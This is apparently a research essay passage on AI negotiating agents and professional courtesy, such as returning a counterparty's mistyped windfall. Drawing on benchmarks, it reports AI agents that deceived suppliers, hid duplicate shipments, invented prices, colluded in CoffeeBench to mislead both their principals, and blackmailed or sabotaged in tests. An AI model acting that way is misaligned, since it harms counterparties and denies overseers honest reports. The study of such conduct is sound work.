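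The California bar said its opinion did not cover errors in copying out agreed terms, so it does not directly contradict the ABA. That distinction helps with the bonds. The dealer and the fund had not agreed on 101 beforehand, but an offer at 10.1 is about as plainly a slip as a missing clause that both sides remember agreeing to. An offer at 100.5 could be a slip or a competitive price, so the fund has a better claim to decide for itself. Just as a lawyer can withdraw, an agent whose principal tells it to do something deceitful can decline and explain why, rather than secretly help the other side.

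In 1992 the ABA advised lawyers who received the other side's confidential papers by accident to stop reading, notify the sender and follow the sender's instructions. No model rule specifically addressed the problem until 2002 (Altman 2011), when the ABA adopted one that requires only prompt notice. Returning the papers unread can hurt the client more than giving notice does, and an official comment leaves that decision to the lawyer's professional judgment unless other law requires it.

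Minor courtesies are simpler. The ABA's commentary on its rules allows a lawyer to agree to a reasonable postponement if it won't harm the client. The Sedona Conference's *The Case for Cooperation*, which is about how opposing lawyers exchange electronic records, goes further and argues that cooperation does not conflict with zealous advocacy, because without cooperation the cost of litigation would keep disputes from being decided on their merits. An AI agent could have the same freedom to grant favors that cost its principal little or nothing, such as giving a late supplier another day when the warehouse is full, without seeking approval for each.

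The comparison with lawyers is limited because a fund that starts using an AI purchasing agent may not know which courtesies the agent will extend. A client can find out the legal profession's rules, and a lawyer who breaks them can lose their license.

### Hiring someone more cooperative than yourself

A principal may also want an agent that doesn't press every advantage. In *Disputing Through Agents*, Gilson and Mnookin argued that clients in a dispute who don't trust each other can cooperate by each hiring a lawyer with a reputation for cooperating.

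An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Two companies are in a legal dispute over $100,000. If both behave reasonably, each ends up with $40,000 after legal costs. If both fight over every document, each gets $25,000. If only one fights, it gets $55,000 and the other gets $10,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so left to themselves they both fight.

Now suppose each company has to name its lawyer before the case begins, and can switch lawyers after seeing the other's choice. A company that hires a fighter will face another fighter and end up with $25,000. If it hires a cooperative lawyer, the other company can safely do the same, and both get $40,000. The lawyers keep cooperating because a reputation that brings in clients for decades is worth more to them than winning this case.

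Croson and Mnookin tested the idea with a laboratory game in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, and the results supported it. Actual clients are harder to satisfy than players in a game. Some will suspect that a lawyer who gets on well with the other side isn't trying, and a lawyer who worries about this may put on a show of aggression.

A firm could choose an AI agent for the same reason, but only if the other side can see the choice and trust it to last. Replacing a lawyer mid-case is slow and obvious, whereas a firm can change an agent's instructions in a minute without anyone outside knowing. The reputation might therefore have to belong to the company that supplies the agent, which serves thousands of firms as a law firm serves many clients. That supplier would have to stop customers from secretly turning the courtesy off, and some customers would reasonably object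 that the agent is supposed to work for them.

### What people ask for when they delegate

If principals mostly wanted their agents to be considerate, the conflict would be smaller. Experiments on this have had mixed results, and they are only indirect evidence because none of those described here involved a counterparty's mistake.

Celso de Melo and coauthors reported in 2018 that people made fairer choices when they programmed an agent to act for them than when they dealt with the other person directly. In a 2019 study, they found that people also cooperated more when they programmed a self-driving car for a situation where selfish choices hurt everyone. They attributed this to people paying less attention to the immediate reward when they write instructions in advance.

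Johnathan Mell and coauthors (2020) challenged the idea that delegation reliably makes people fairer. In three studies, they examined which negotiating tactics people approve of, including deception by an agent acting for them. Approval depended on people's own experience of negotiating, and those with bad experiences were more likely to approve of deception. A purchasing manager who has dealt with dishonest suppliers for twenty years might therefore set up a harsher agent than a student in a laboratory would.

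The least encouraging results come from Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In one task, participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Roughly three-quarters were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for what to report, and 12–16% were honest when they only set it a goal by choosing how far it should favor profit over accuracy.

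Differences between the experiments probably explain much of the disagreement. De Melo's participants made specific choices that affected another player. Participants in the die-rolling task could ask for more profit without writing down a lie, and the money came from the researchers, so no other player lost money. Fairness and honesty are also separate, and someone may share generously with another player but see little harm in a false report when the money comes from a research budget.

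This makes the setup screen important for AI agents. A slider that runs from "balanced" to "maximum savings" closely resembles the goal-setting version of the die task. Many firms would move it toward maximum savings, and their agents might then keep the proceeds of typing errors without anyone at the firm having considered the matter. A supplier of agents could instead ask a concrete question, such as "If a seller types 10.1 instead of 101, should the agent buy, query the price or walk away?" Firms would probably give kinder answers, though this needs testing, and they would at least have made a decision.

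*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that machines were often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. When an agent simply complies, its principal loses the chance to reconsider that a hesitant human assistant would have given. The language models in the experiments are now well out of date, but a principal should not count on an agent to hesitate.

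### What developers tell their models

Developers have begun to write down how their models should treat people the models don't represent. These documents are good evidence of what the developers want, but weaker evidence of how the models behave.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, distinguishes Claude's principals from everyone else in a conversation. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. It should also be courteous to other AI agents if they maintain basic courtesy themselves, a condition similar to Dees and Cramton's, and may treat them with suspicion if they turn out to be adversarial.

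This rules out lying to the bond dealer. If the dealer asks whether the price looked right, Claude should not pretend that it did. But an agent can be considerate in its messages and still keep the $909,000, so the passage does not settle who gets the money. Anthropic also wants Claude to follow a business customer's unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate reason, and to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. "Buy as cheaply as possible" is ambiguous once the seller has plainly mistyped the price.

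OpenAI rewrote its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the spec's five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Forgiving an obvious error is a professional norm among many dealers, so this value is the closest either company comes to telling a model to honor the courtesy.

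However, the same spec is founded on faithfulness to what people intend. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. In 2025, OpenAI also added guidance that an agent should work like a consultant under an agreed scope of work, which covers its permitted actions and costs (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). A fund that hired a consultant to buy bonds would be surprised if the consultant gave up $909,000 of the fund's money as a courtesy to a counterparty.

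The new spec also states that a model may help a user reflect but should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). An agent might correctly predict that the fund's trustees would be ashamed to keep the dealer's money, but it should still tell them about the error and let them decide.

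Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The bond offer would be a better example. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells a model to check before taking costly actions if its own user may have mistyped something. An example about the other side's typo would show how much of that care extends to people the model doesn't represent.

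| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the other side | Honest and considerate | Attentive to those affected |
| Whose interests the model advances | Its principals' | Those of the people directing it, within OpenAI's limits |
| Professional courtesies | No specific rule on forgiving errors | Follow relevant norms by default |
| If the instructions are unclear | Ask when the ambiguity is genuine | Seek clarification as needed |

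Neither company's document has an explicit rule on whether an agent should keep or return the windfall. Both favor having the agent ask, which raises the question of whom it should ask and how often.

### Who should decide?

There are four realistic candidates, and a firm can combine them.

| Who decides | What happens to the offer at 10.1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through a default | The agent queries the price or holds the bonds until it hears from its principal | The developer does not know the market or whose money is at stake |
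| The principal, through a policy | The agent does what the firm chose in advance, such as repricing the trade at 100.7 | Many firms will never write one |
| The market, through an error-trade rule | An official cancels or reprices the trade | Private deals have no such official, and small errors fall within the limits |
| A person, above a set sum | A manager rules on the $909,000 and the agent handles smaller cases | The answer may come too late |

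If the market has a rule, that rule should take priority. Everyone who trades there has accepted it, so following it requires no generosity from the agent or its principal. The principal's own policy should come next, as long as it is lawful. Often the principal will have given no answer, and the developer's default should then apply. That default should be cautious enough that neither side loses much before a person reviews the case.

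The set sum can come from a rough calculation. Let W be the windfall, m the chance that the price really is a mistake, and q the chance that the principal would want something other than what the agent is about to do. If asking a manager costs c in time and delay, it is worth asking when

m × q × W > c.

Suppose c is $50 and q is 10%. At 10.1 the price is almost certainly a mistake, so the left side is about $90,900 and the agent should ask. At 100.5 the windfall is $5,000, and if there is only a 5% chance that the dealer mistyped, the left side is $25. That is less than c, so the agent should buy the bonds without asking. Without m in the formula, the agent would interrupt its manager over every good price.

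The agent doesn't have to ask before it buys. In a fast market, it could accept the offer, hold the bonds rather than resell them, and tell both its manager and the dealer what it had noticed. This ties up $101,000 for an hour or so, and it leaves the dealer better off than if a less scrupulous buyer had bought them first. But a developer should allow this only if the agent reliably reports what it has done, because to an outsider, the purchase looks the same as one made to exploit the dealer's mistake.

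Asking the manager may also settle the matter, because once the agent has recognized the error, the fund may have no right to keep the money under the law of mistake. The manager may therefore have less to decide than the size of the sum suggests. Where the law leaves a real choice, as with a desperate supplier or a late delivery, an annual budget would work better than asking each time. A firm could let its agent spend up to $20,000 a year on giving counterparties extra time and easier terms, and review how the agent had used it.

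Principals should be able to turn most courtesies off. Nobody could safely trust an agent with money if it forgave debts against its principal's instructions, even out of kindness. But a principal should not be able to make its agent lie to the dealer about what the agent noticed. A principal that manages other people's money can publish its policy, as the pension fund could in the documents it sends to savers, so that the $9 comes from people who had a chance to object.

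## How do AI agents behave now when restraint costs money, and how do people treat them?

A limited search found no study that tests whether an AI agent exploits a counterparty's obvious mistake, such as offering bonds at 10.1 instead of 101. The nearest evidence comes from simulated businesses in which agents kept goods they had not paid for, and from bargaining experiments in which one agent could take advantage of another that was weaker or knew less. Most of these experiments measure greed or honesty, so they provide little evidence about forgiveness.

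### Keeping the extra box

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, gives each model $500, a simulated vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model has to negotiate with suppliers. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can also deal with each other.

In September 2026 Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Each model ran the business alone six times, then all three competed in four arena games. According to the company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed.

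Of these experiments, the one with duplicate shipments most closely resembles a typing error. A supplier that sends the same order twice has usually made a mistake, and the buyer is the first to know. But a supplier can often reclaim goods it sent by mistake, so hiding them is worse than discourteous. An agent that hides what it may legally have to return seems unlikely to volunteer a gain it could lawfully keep. By writing the policy down, Grok also decided every later case in advance, whereas a human shopkeeper might have felt differently about each supplier.

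Earlier Claude models took advantage of counterparties in trouble. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude had sold KitKats and Snickers to desperate rivals at a considerable markup. It had also steered competitors toward expensive suppliers, then denied doing so months later in the simulation. Claude Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds across six arena runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. The number of broken truces is a poor measure of bad manners, because the truces were part of schemes to coordinate prices and customers would probably have gained when they collapsed.

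| Model | Average final balance when running alone | Conduct reported, alone or in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competitors' quotes, paid almost no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories |

All four models misbehaved, so their balances can't show whether honesty would have cost them money. Claude Opus 4.8 is a better test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it joined price cartels less often than earlier models and that testers found none of the deception they had seen before, but it also made less money. Honesty may not fully explain the lower earnings, because Opus 4.8 also did worse on one of the company's robotics tests, where there was nobody to deceive. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026)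 describes the next model's conduct as a step back toward that of the earlier models, with a habit of rationalizing what it did.

The suppliers were simulated, and a model that suspects this may see no harm in keeping an extra box. Andon Labs also tells its models to make as much money as they can, which gives them little scope to be generous. Many firms will give their agents similar instructions, so the results are still a useful warning.

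Agents can also be too obliging to each other. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), AI agents ran businesses in a simulated coffee market, and the boards of two roasting companies each wanted $20,000 of revenue. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra politely suggested that the roasters each buy 30 kilograms of coffee from the other at $1,000 a kilogram. Each would have recorded $30,000 of revenue without serving a customer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but declined in all three of its runs, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in most of theirs. A cooperative agent may therefore help its counterparty mislead both their principals.

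### What agents do with inside knowledge

Suppose a seller would accept anything above $1 for a bag of rice, and a buyer would pay up to $2. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they are bargaining over how to split the $1 difference. If the seller knows the buyer's limit but the buyer doesn't know the seller's, standard theory predicts that the seller will get most of it.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested this with five language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model bargained against a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with 80 trials for each arrangement of who knew what. With every model, the side that knew less did better, taking 58 to 70 cents of each dollar at stake.

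The researchers traced this mainly to the offers. An agent that did not know the other side's limit usually opened with a demand beyond it, which worked like a commitment to a tough position. An agent that knew the limit opened with a milder demand and conceded more, as if finding a possible deal were enough.

The informed agents probably settled for less because they were weak bargainers, not out of the restraint a purchasing manager might show a desperate supplier, since they were also trying to mislead their opponents. GPT-5.2, itself one of the five models, rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness, even to their own disadvantage). They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which mostly meant misleading claims that stopped short of lies. In one exchange, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". People haggle like this too, and Carr would have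 called it part of the game.

Training a small model for profit stopped it from bargaining softly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The only reward was the money the model made from bargaining.

A trained buyer pushed the price down by about 45 cents for each dollar at stake. A trained seller pushed it up by 35 or 47 cents, depending on the training method. With the harsher method, the untrained buyer paid more on average than the goods were worth to it. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 for the trained buyer and by as much as 0.72 for the trained seller, although nothing in the training rewarded deception.

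When one model was trained to play both sides, prices shifted in the seller's favor and the agents closed fewer deals, which wasted up to 14 cents of each dollar they could have shared.

The training results come from one small model with its written reasoning switched off, and larger models might respond differently. But a firm could easily train its purchasing agent the same way, by rewarding it for the savings it achieves. Each courtesy costs money, so such training would tend to remove courtesies unless the reward also counted the value of future dealings.

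### When the principal checks in

In experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents behaved worse when the user they worked for was watching. The researchers ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, across seven games, such as selling a used car, sharing camping supplies and dividing $100. In half of the runs, one agent could consult a user during the negotiation. Another language model played this user, so the results may not carry over exactly to real people.

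Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gains were largest in haggling over one price or dividing the $100, where an extra dollar for one side normally comes from the other. The gains were not significant in two games where both sides could benefit by swapping items they valued differently. Having a user seems to have made agents tougher but no better at finding deals that suited both sides.

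Agents with a user made about five offers per negotiation, compared with three for agents without one, and generally conceded less each time. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17% of runs, compared with 3% for agents without a user. One user told the agent that a figure was "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

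The researchers separately counted outright misbehavior toward the counterparty, which rose from 2.6% of runs to 5.5%. Most of it was false statements about the negotiation itself, such as claiming that the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when it had raised it by $200, from $10,800 to $11,000. Some of these were probably honest mistakes. Inventing urgency is harder to excuse, and agents did this in 0.9% of runs with a user, up from 0.2%. One agent threatened to turn to other buyers when there weren't any.

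| Model | Misbehavior toward the counterparty without a user | With a user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4% | 0.4% |

Longer conversations explain about a third of the increase. When the user answered every question with "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared, but misbehavior was still more common than without a user.

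Pan and colleagues found essentially no link between agents misbehaving and earning more. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train the misbehavior away, because the agents' principals would lose nothing. It is harder to ask an agent to return a windfall, because its principal would lose money.

### Strong agents against weak ones

Two human dealers are usually close enough in ability that each will sometimes need the other's patience, but AI agents can be very unequal, and the more capable one may have little need for favors.

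*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had language models buy and sell goods on behalf of consumers. The test used 100 real products, including vehicles, electronics and property, and gave the buyers five budgets, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*. Larger and more advanced models negotiated larger discounts as buyers, and the strongest also conceded less as sellers. Some agents harmed their own principals, for example by going over budget or selling below cost.

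In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a strong buyer could push weak sellers into losing deals. When no price could have benefited both sides, the seller should have walked away, but GPT-4.1 accepted a losing deal 11.5% of the time when OpenAI's o3 was the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. When o3 bargained against itself, neither copy ever accepted one. Evidently, only the other side's ability limited what o3 took, not concern for a weaker agent.

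In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then haggled over items such as snowboards and books without asking anyone for approval. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterward to exchange the goods.

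Anthropic also ran three markets whose deals did not count. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

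The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results that Haiku got them.

This is a problem for any courtesy that depends on the injured party complaining. Bicchieri's dealers follow their norm partly because others may punish them for breaking it, but the bike's owner doesn't know it could have sold for $27 more. A typo is easier to spot afterward, so courtesies toward people who make mistakes may survive better among unequal agents than restraint over price.

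Telling the agents how to behave made little difference. One employee asked for gentle negotiation because the other side would be coworkers, while another wanted the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price, once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, a firm that wants a courteous agent may need more than one friendly sentence in its instructions.

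### Agents that give too much away

Some agents instead give away too much. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared people with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the same games, where groups of three traded colored chips that each player valued differently. The models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have gained them little or lost them money.

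Groups of GPT-4o agents still did about as well as groups of people. In the version with three kinds of chip, the agents captured 62% of the possible gains and the people captured 59%. The agents traded only with each other, so whatever one generous agent gave away went to another generous agent. A lone agent with these habits would do much worse against a firm that bargains hard.

Newer tests suggest that whether an agent is too kind depends on the model. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) told models to be selfish and counted the trades they made that didn't benefit them. Two Llama models made far more such trades than the others. The vending-machine results, by contrast, show no sign that the strongest recent models are too kind.

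A gullible agent can also look generous, because it doesn't look for advantages to press. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace simulated a market with 100 buying agents and 300 selling agents. According to Sumsub's *Microsoft Study Sees AI Shopping Agents Easily Duped By Scams* (2025), the buyers repeatedly fell for malicious sellers and consistently took the first search result when they had many.

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues followed up with a smaller market in which one agent sold coffee beans to another. The beans were worth $4 each to the seller and $8 to the buyer. When GPT-5 played both roles without special instructions, all 1,000 negotiations ended in deals that benefited both sides. The researchers then gave the buyer thousands of strange arguments to try.

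| Selling agent | Share of negotiations in which it sold at a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

At a rate of one loss per 200 negotiations, a firm with 10,000 negotiations a year would suffer 50 losses, and a hostile counterparty could keep using whichever argument had worked.

The most relevant weakness is giving in to false claims of error. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), people haggled with a language model that was selling a car. One successful tactic was to accuse the model of a mistake it had not made. The model tended to agree and then make concessions. The researchers themselves found an extreme case in which the model kept the car and gave the buyer a large sum of money. That model is long out of date, but the experiment shows that people will invent errors if it gets them a better price. This is another reason for a courteous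 agent to check that a mistake happened.

Michelle Vaccaro and coauthors at MIT reported in 2025 on a competition in which people around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Agents with a warm style generally did well, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Different people designed the agents, so those who chose warmth may also have been better at writing instructions. An agent can also be warm in tone without conceding anything, for example by thanking the bond dealer and keeping the $909,000.

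### How people treat a cooperative machine

A courtesy lasts only if enough people return it, so an agent's restraint also depends on how people treat agents. The chip-trading experiment gives some idea of how people treat each other. Its 216 human players were strangers from an online panel with no reputation to protect, and each received a bonus equal to the gains from one of their two games. They still tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips.

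This may overstate their sense of fairness. Players valued the chips differently and did not know each other's values, so trading equal numbers of chips did not necessarily mean trading equal value. Equal numbers may just have been an easy rule to follow. When the researchers asked about strategy afterward, players mentioned making a profit in 112 answers and working together in 56.

People seem less considerate toward machines than toward each other. In nine experiments that Jurgis Karpus and coauthors published in *iScience* in 2021, people played simple economic games with either another person or an AI agent. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, the players expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less and were more willing to exploit it when they expected it to be kind.

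These players expected the machine to behave well and took advantage of it. In Bicchieri's terms, they believed it would follow the norm but apparently did not feel that they owed it the same. This differs from ordinary distrust, which might fade once people see a machine behave well.

The result does not hold everywhere. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Karpus and coauthors found that Americans cooperated less with machines than with people, while Japanese participants treated the two about equally. The Americans also felt less guilt about exploiting a machine than a person, a difference that was smaller in Japan. People in different countries may therefore treat the same trading agent quite differently.

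More experience with a cooperative machine may not make people much more cooperative toward it. In a 2019 experiment by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and coauthors, people played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with a person or a bot, and the researchers sometimes misled them about which it was. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but only when the partners thought the bots were human. When partners knew they were playing with a machine, its continued cooperation did not restore the advantage. A firm could exploit this by hiding that its negotiator is an AI, but it would be deceiving the people whose good faith it wanted.

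The example of the two dealers gives a rough idea of what this would do to reciprocity. There, each mistake cost the dealer who made it 150 and was worth 100 to the other, and a mistake happened in one period out of ten. Suppose that one dealer is now an AI agent that always forgives, and that the human dealer forgives only a fraction r of the agent's mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.99, forgiving pays for the agent's principal only if

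100 ≤ 99 × 0.05 × (150r − 100), or r ≥ 0.80.

If the human refuses more than about one request in five, the agent would do better to stop forgiving. A dealer who forgives people but sees no reason to forgive a machine would soon pass that limit.

The limit depends on the agent forgiving the human every time. Karpus's games gave the machine no chance to respond to bad treatment, whereas an agent in business can remember who refused and treat them accordingly. People may behave better once they learn that the agent might not forgive their own next typing error.

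People have exploited at least one AI that was running a real business. Huang and colleagues recount how Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI vending-machine operator into giving away snacks and accepting deals at a loss. The journalists were testing the system, so their behavior doesn't show how ordinary customers would act, but it does show how little effort exploiting such a system can take.

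The laboratory games also leave out the principal, the firm or person the agent acts for. A player who takes points from an AI partner may reasonably think that nobody is worse off, but someone who keeps an agent's mistaken payment takes money from the principal. An agent that asks for a mistake to be excused could say whose money it is. A dealer might feel no guilt about keeping a windfall from software, but feel differently on learning that the money belongs to a nurses' pension fund.

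## How could an agent be trained to respect unwritten norms?

Developers usually train an agent with examples or a reward, and neither suits courtesy well. When a purchasing manager decides not to press a supplier for a lower price, the records show an ordinary price and no sign that a lower one was available. When a dealer lets the other side out of a mistyped trade, the reason is more likely to be in a phone call or chat message than in the trading data. A reward for profit is worse, because it counts the forgiven $909,000 as a loss. In the experiments described here, models learned other kinds of rules, such as not blackmailing people and queueing in a zigzag, so the results are indirect evidence about courtesy between traders.

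### What a stated objective leaves out

Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't mention quality, but both sides know that the buyer doesn't have to pay for rotten peas. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses this example to compare contracts with the rewards that developers give to AI systems. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, and covering even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Contracts still work because courts, customs and the fear of a bad reputation fill the gaps.

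A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its way. A human worker paid only to move the boxes would walk around the vase, knowing that the employer would be angry and might deduct the cost. The instruction "Buy bonds as cheaply as possible" also leaves things unsaid, which a human trader fills in by thinking about how other dealers would react.

Adding more rewards may not close the gap, because some goals are much easier to measure than others. Economists have found that a strong reward for a measurable task draws effort away from tasks that can't be measured. Teachers paid for test scores, for example, may spend less time on creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that it is sometimes better to reward the measurable task less. A developer could give a bond-buying agent no reward for savings on trades more than 10% away from the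 market price. The agent would miss some genuine bargains and still have no reason to return the mistyped bonds, but its training would no longer reward it for keeping them.

A developer could also reward wider results, such as how many suppliers stay with the firm. That would give the agent some incentive to be courteous, but a supplier may leave a year after an insult, and the agent would have to work out which of several thousand decisions caused it to leave.

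Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can predict which actions a community would punish and count that against those actions, even if nobody imposes the penalty. They don't think listing a community's values would work, because values vary too much with the setting. Predicting punishment differs from learning what one person prefers, since a trader may privately want to keep the $909,000 and still know that other dealers would condemn it. Researchers now use the term "normative competence" for the ability to infer a community's unwritten rules from behavior and sanctions, and to act on them.

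### Telling the agent the norm

The simplest approach is to write the norm down and give it to the agent. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps in a simulated community with a hidden rule. GPT-5.6 Sol completed its errands without breaking the rule in 44.0% of tests when it had to work the rule out, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. When told, it succeeded in every test of rules about where it could go, but in 84.8% of tests of rules about sharing seats and doors.

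Someone also has to know the norm well enough to write it down. This is hard when the written code is stricter about mistakes than everyday practice, as it is among currency dealers.

Vague instructions cause trouble in unfamiliar situations. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers who express values as plain text end up constantly patching principles that fail in new contexts. But an agent given precise instructions can obey the words and still defeat the purpose. Edelman and colleagues warn that trading bots may comply with regulations as written while taking advantage of what the rules were meant to protect. An agent told to return windfalls from trades priced more than 10% away from the market might keep the windfall from a trade at 9.9%.

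### Teaching the reasons

An agent that understands why the courtesy exists might handle the 9.9% case better. The best evidence for teaching reasons comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The paper addresses a serious failure in older Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged rival systems in fictional tests when this would help them reach a goal.

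The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted. This reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3%.

Examples quite unlike the tests, in which the assistant gave careful advice to a user facing a dilemma, worked even more efficiently. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice did as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs helped too, cutting one model's blackmail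 rate from 65% to 19%.

A developer could write similar conversations about courtesy. In one, a bond trader might ask what to do about an offer at 10.1, and the assistant would discuss who loses the money, whether the trader would want the same treatment, and whether the trader's clients should decide. Other conversations should reach different answers. For example, an assistant advising a Nasdaq dealer in 1993 should explain why the "professional" way to quote was bad for customers.

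But almost everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, while dealers in different markets disagree about who must forgive what. An agent that reasons well may think to ask whether a custom exists, but it can't find the answer by reasoning alone. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its reward when its training encourages this. A firm that later trains its agent to maximize savings may encourage it, much as training for profit made Miceli-Barone and colleagues' small model less honest.

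Researchers at Anthropic seem divided on how far such lessons carry over. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. An agent might therefore advise a trader in a chat not to keep the mistyped bonds, then keep them when trading by itself.

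Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) are more optimistic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI systems search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models and on tests that the systems had not trained against, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But each of the ten problems already had a public test, so the systems could measure their progress. Courtesy toward counterparties has no such test, and building one would probably help more than adding training examples.

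### Inferring limits from what people pass up

If nobody can state the norm, an agent might learn it by studying what experienced traders decline to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an expert's goal from the expert's behavior. A variant called inverse constraint learning, or inverse constrained reinforcement learning, starts with a known goal and infers the limits the expert observes while pursuing it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes these limits as forbidding "highly rewarding behavior that the expert nevertheless chose not to take", which is very close to a definition of forbearance.

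*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the procedure. This example applies it to 340 invented bond offers, 300 close to the market price and 40 more than 20% below it.

1. Train a program to seek profit with no limits. It takes all 40 cheap offers and spends the rest of its money on 280 ordinary ones.
2. Compare it with human dealers, who took all 300 ordinary offers but kept only 2 of the cheap ones.
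3. Score each possible rule c by J(program, c) − J(dealers, c), where J counts the trades that break the rule. A rule against the cheap offers scores 40 − 2 = 38, while a rule against the ordinary ones scores 280 − 300 = −20.
4. Adopt the rule with the highest score, retrain the program to break it no more often than the dealers do, and repeat.

The method depends on records of offers that dealers declined and trades they cancelled, so a trading network's log of error requests would be more useful than its price history.

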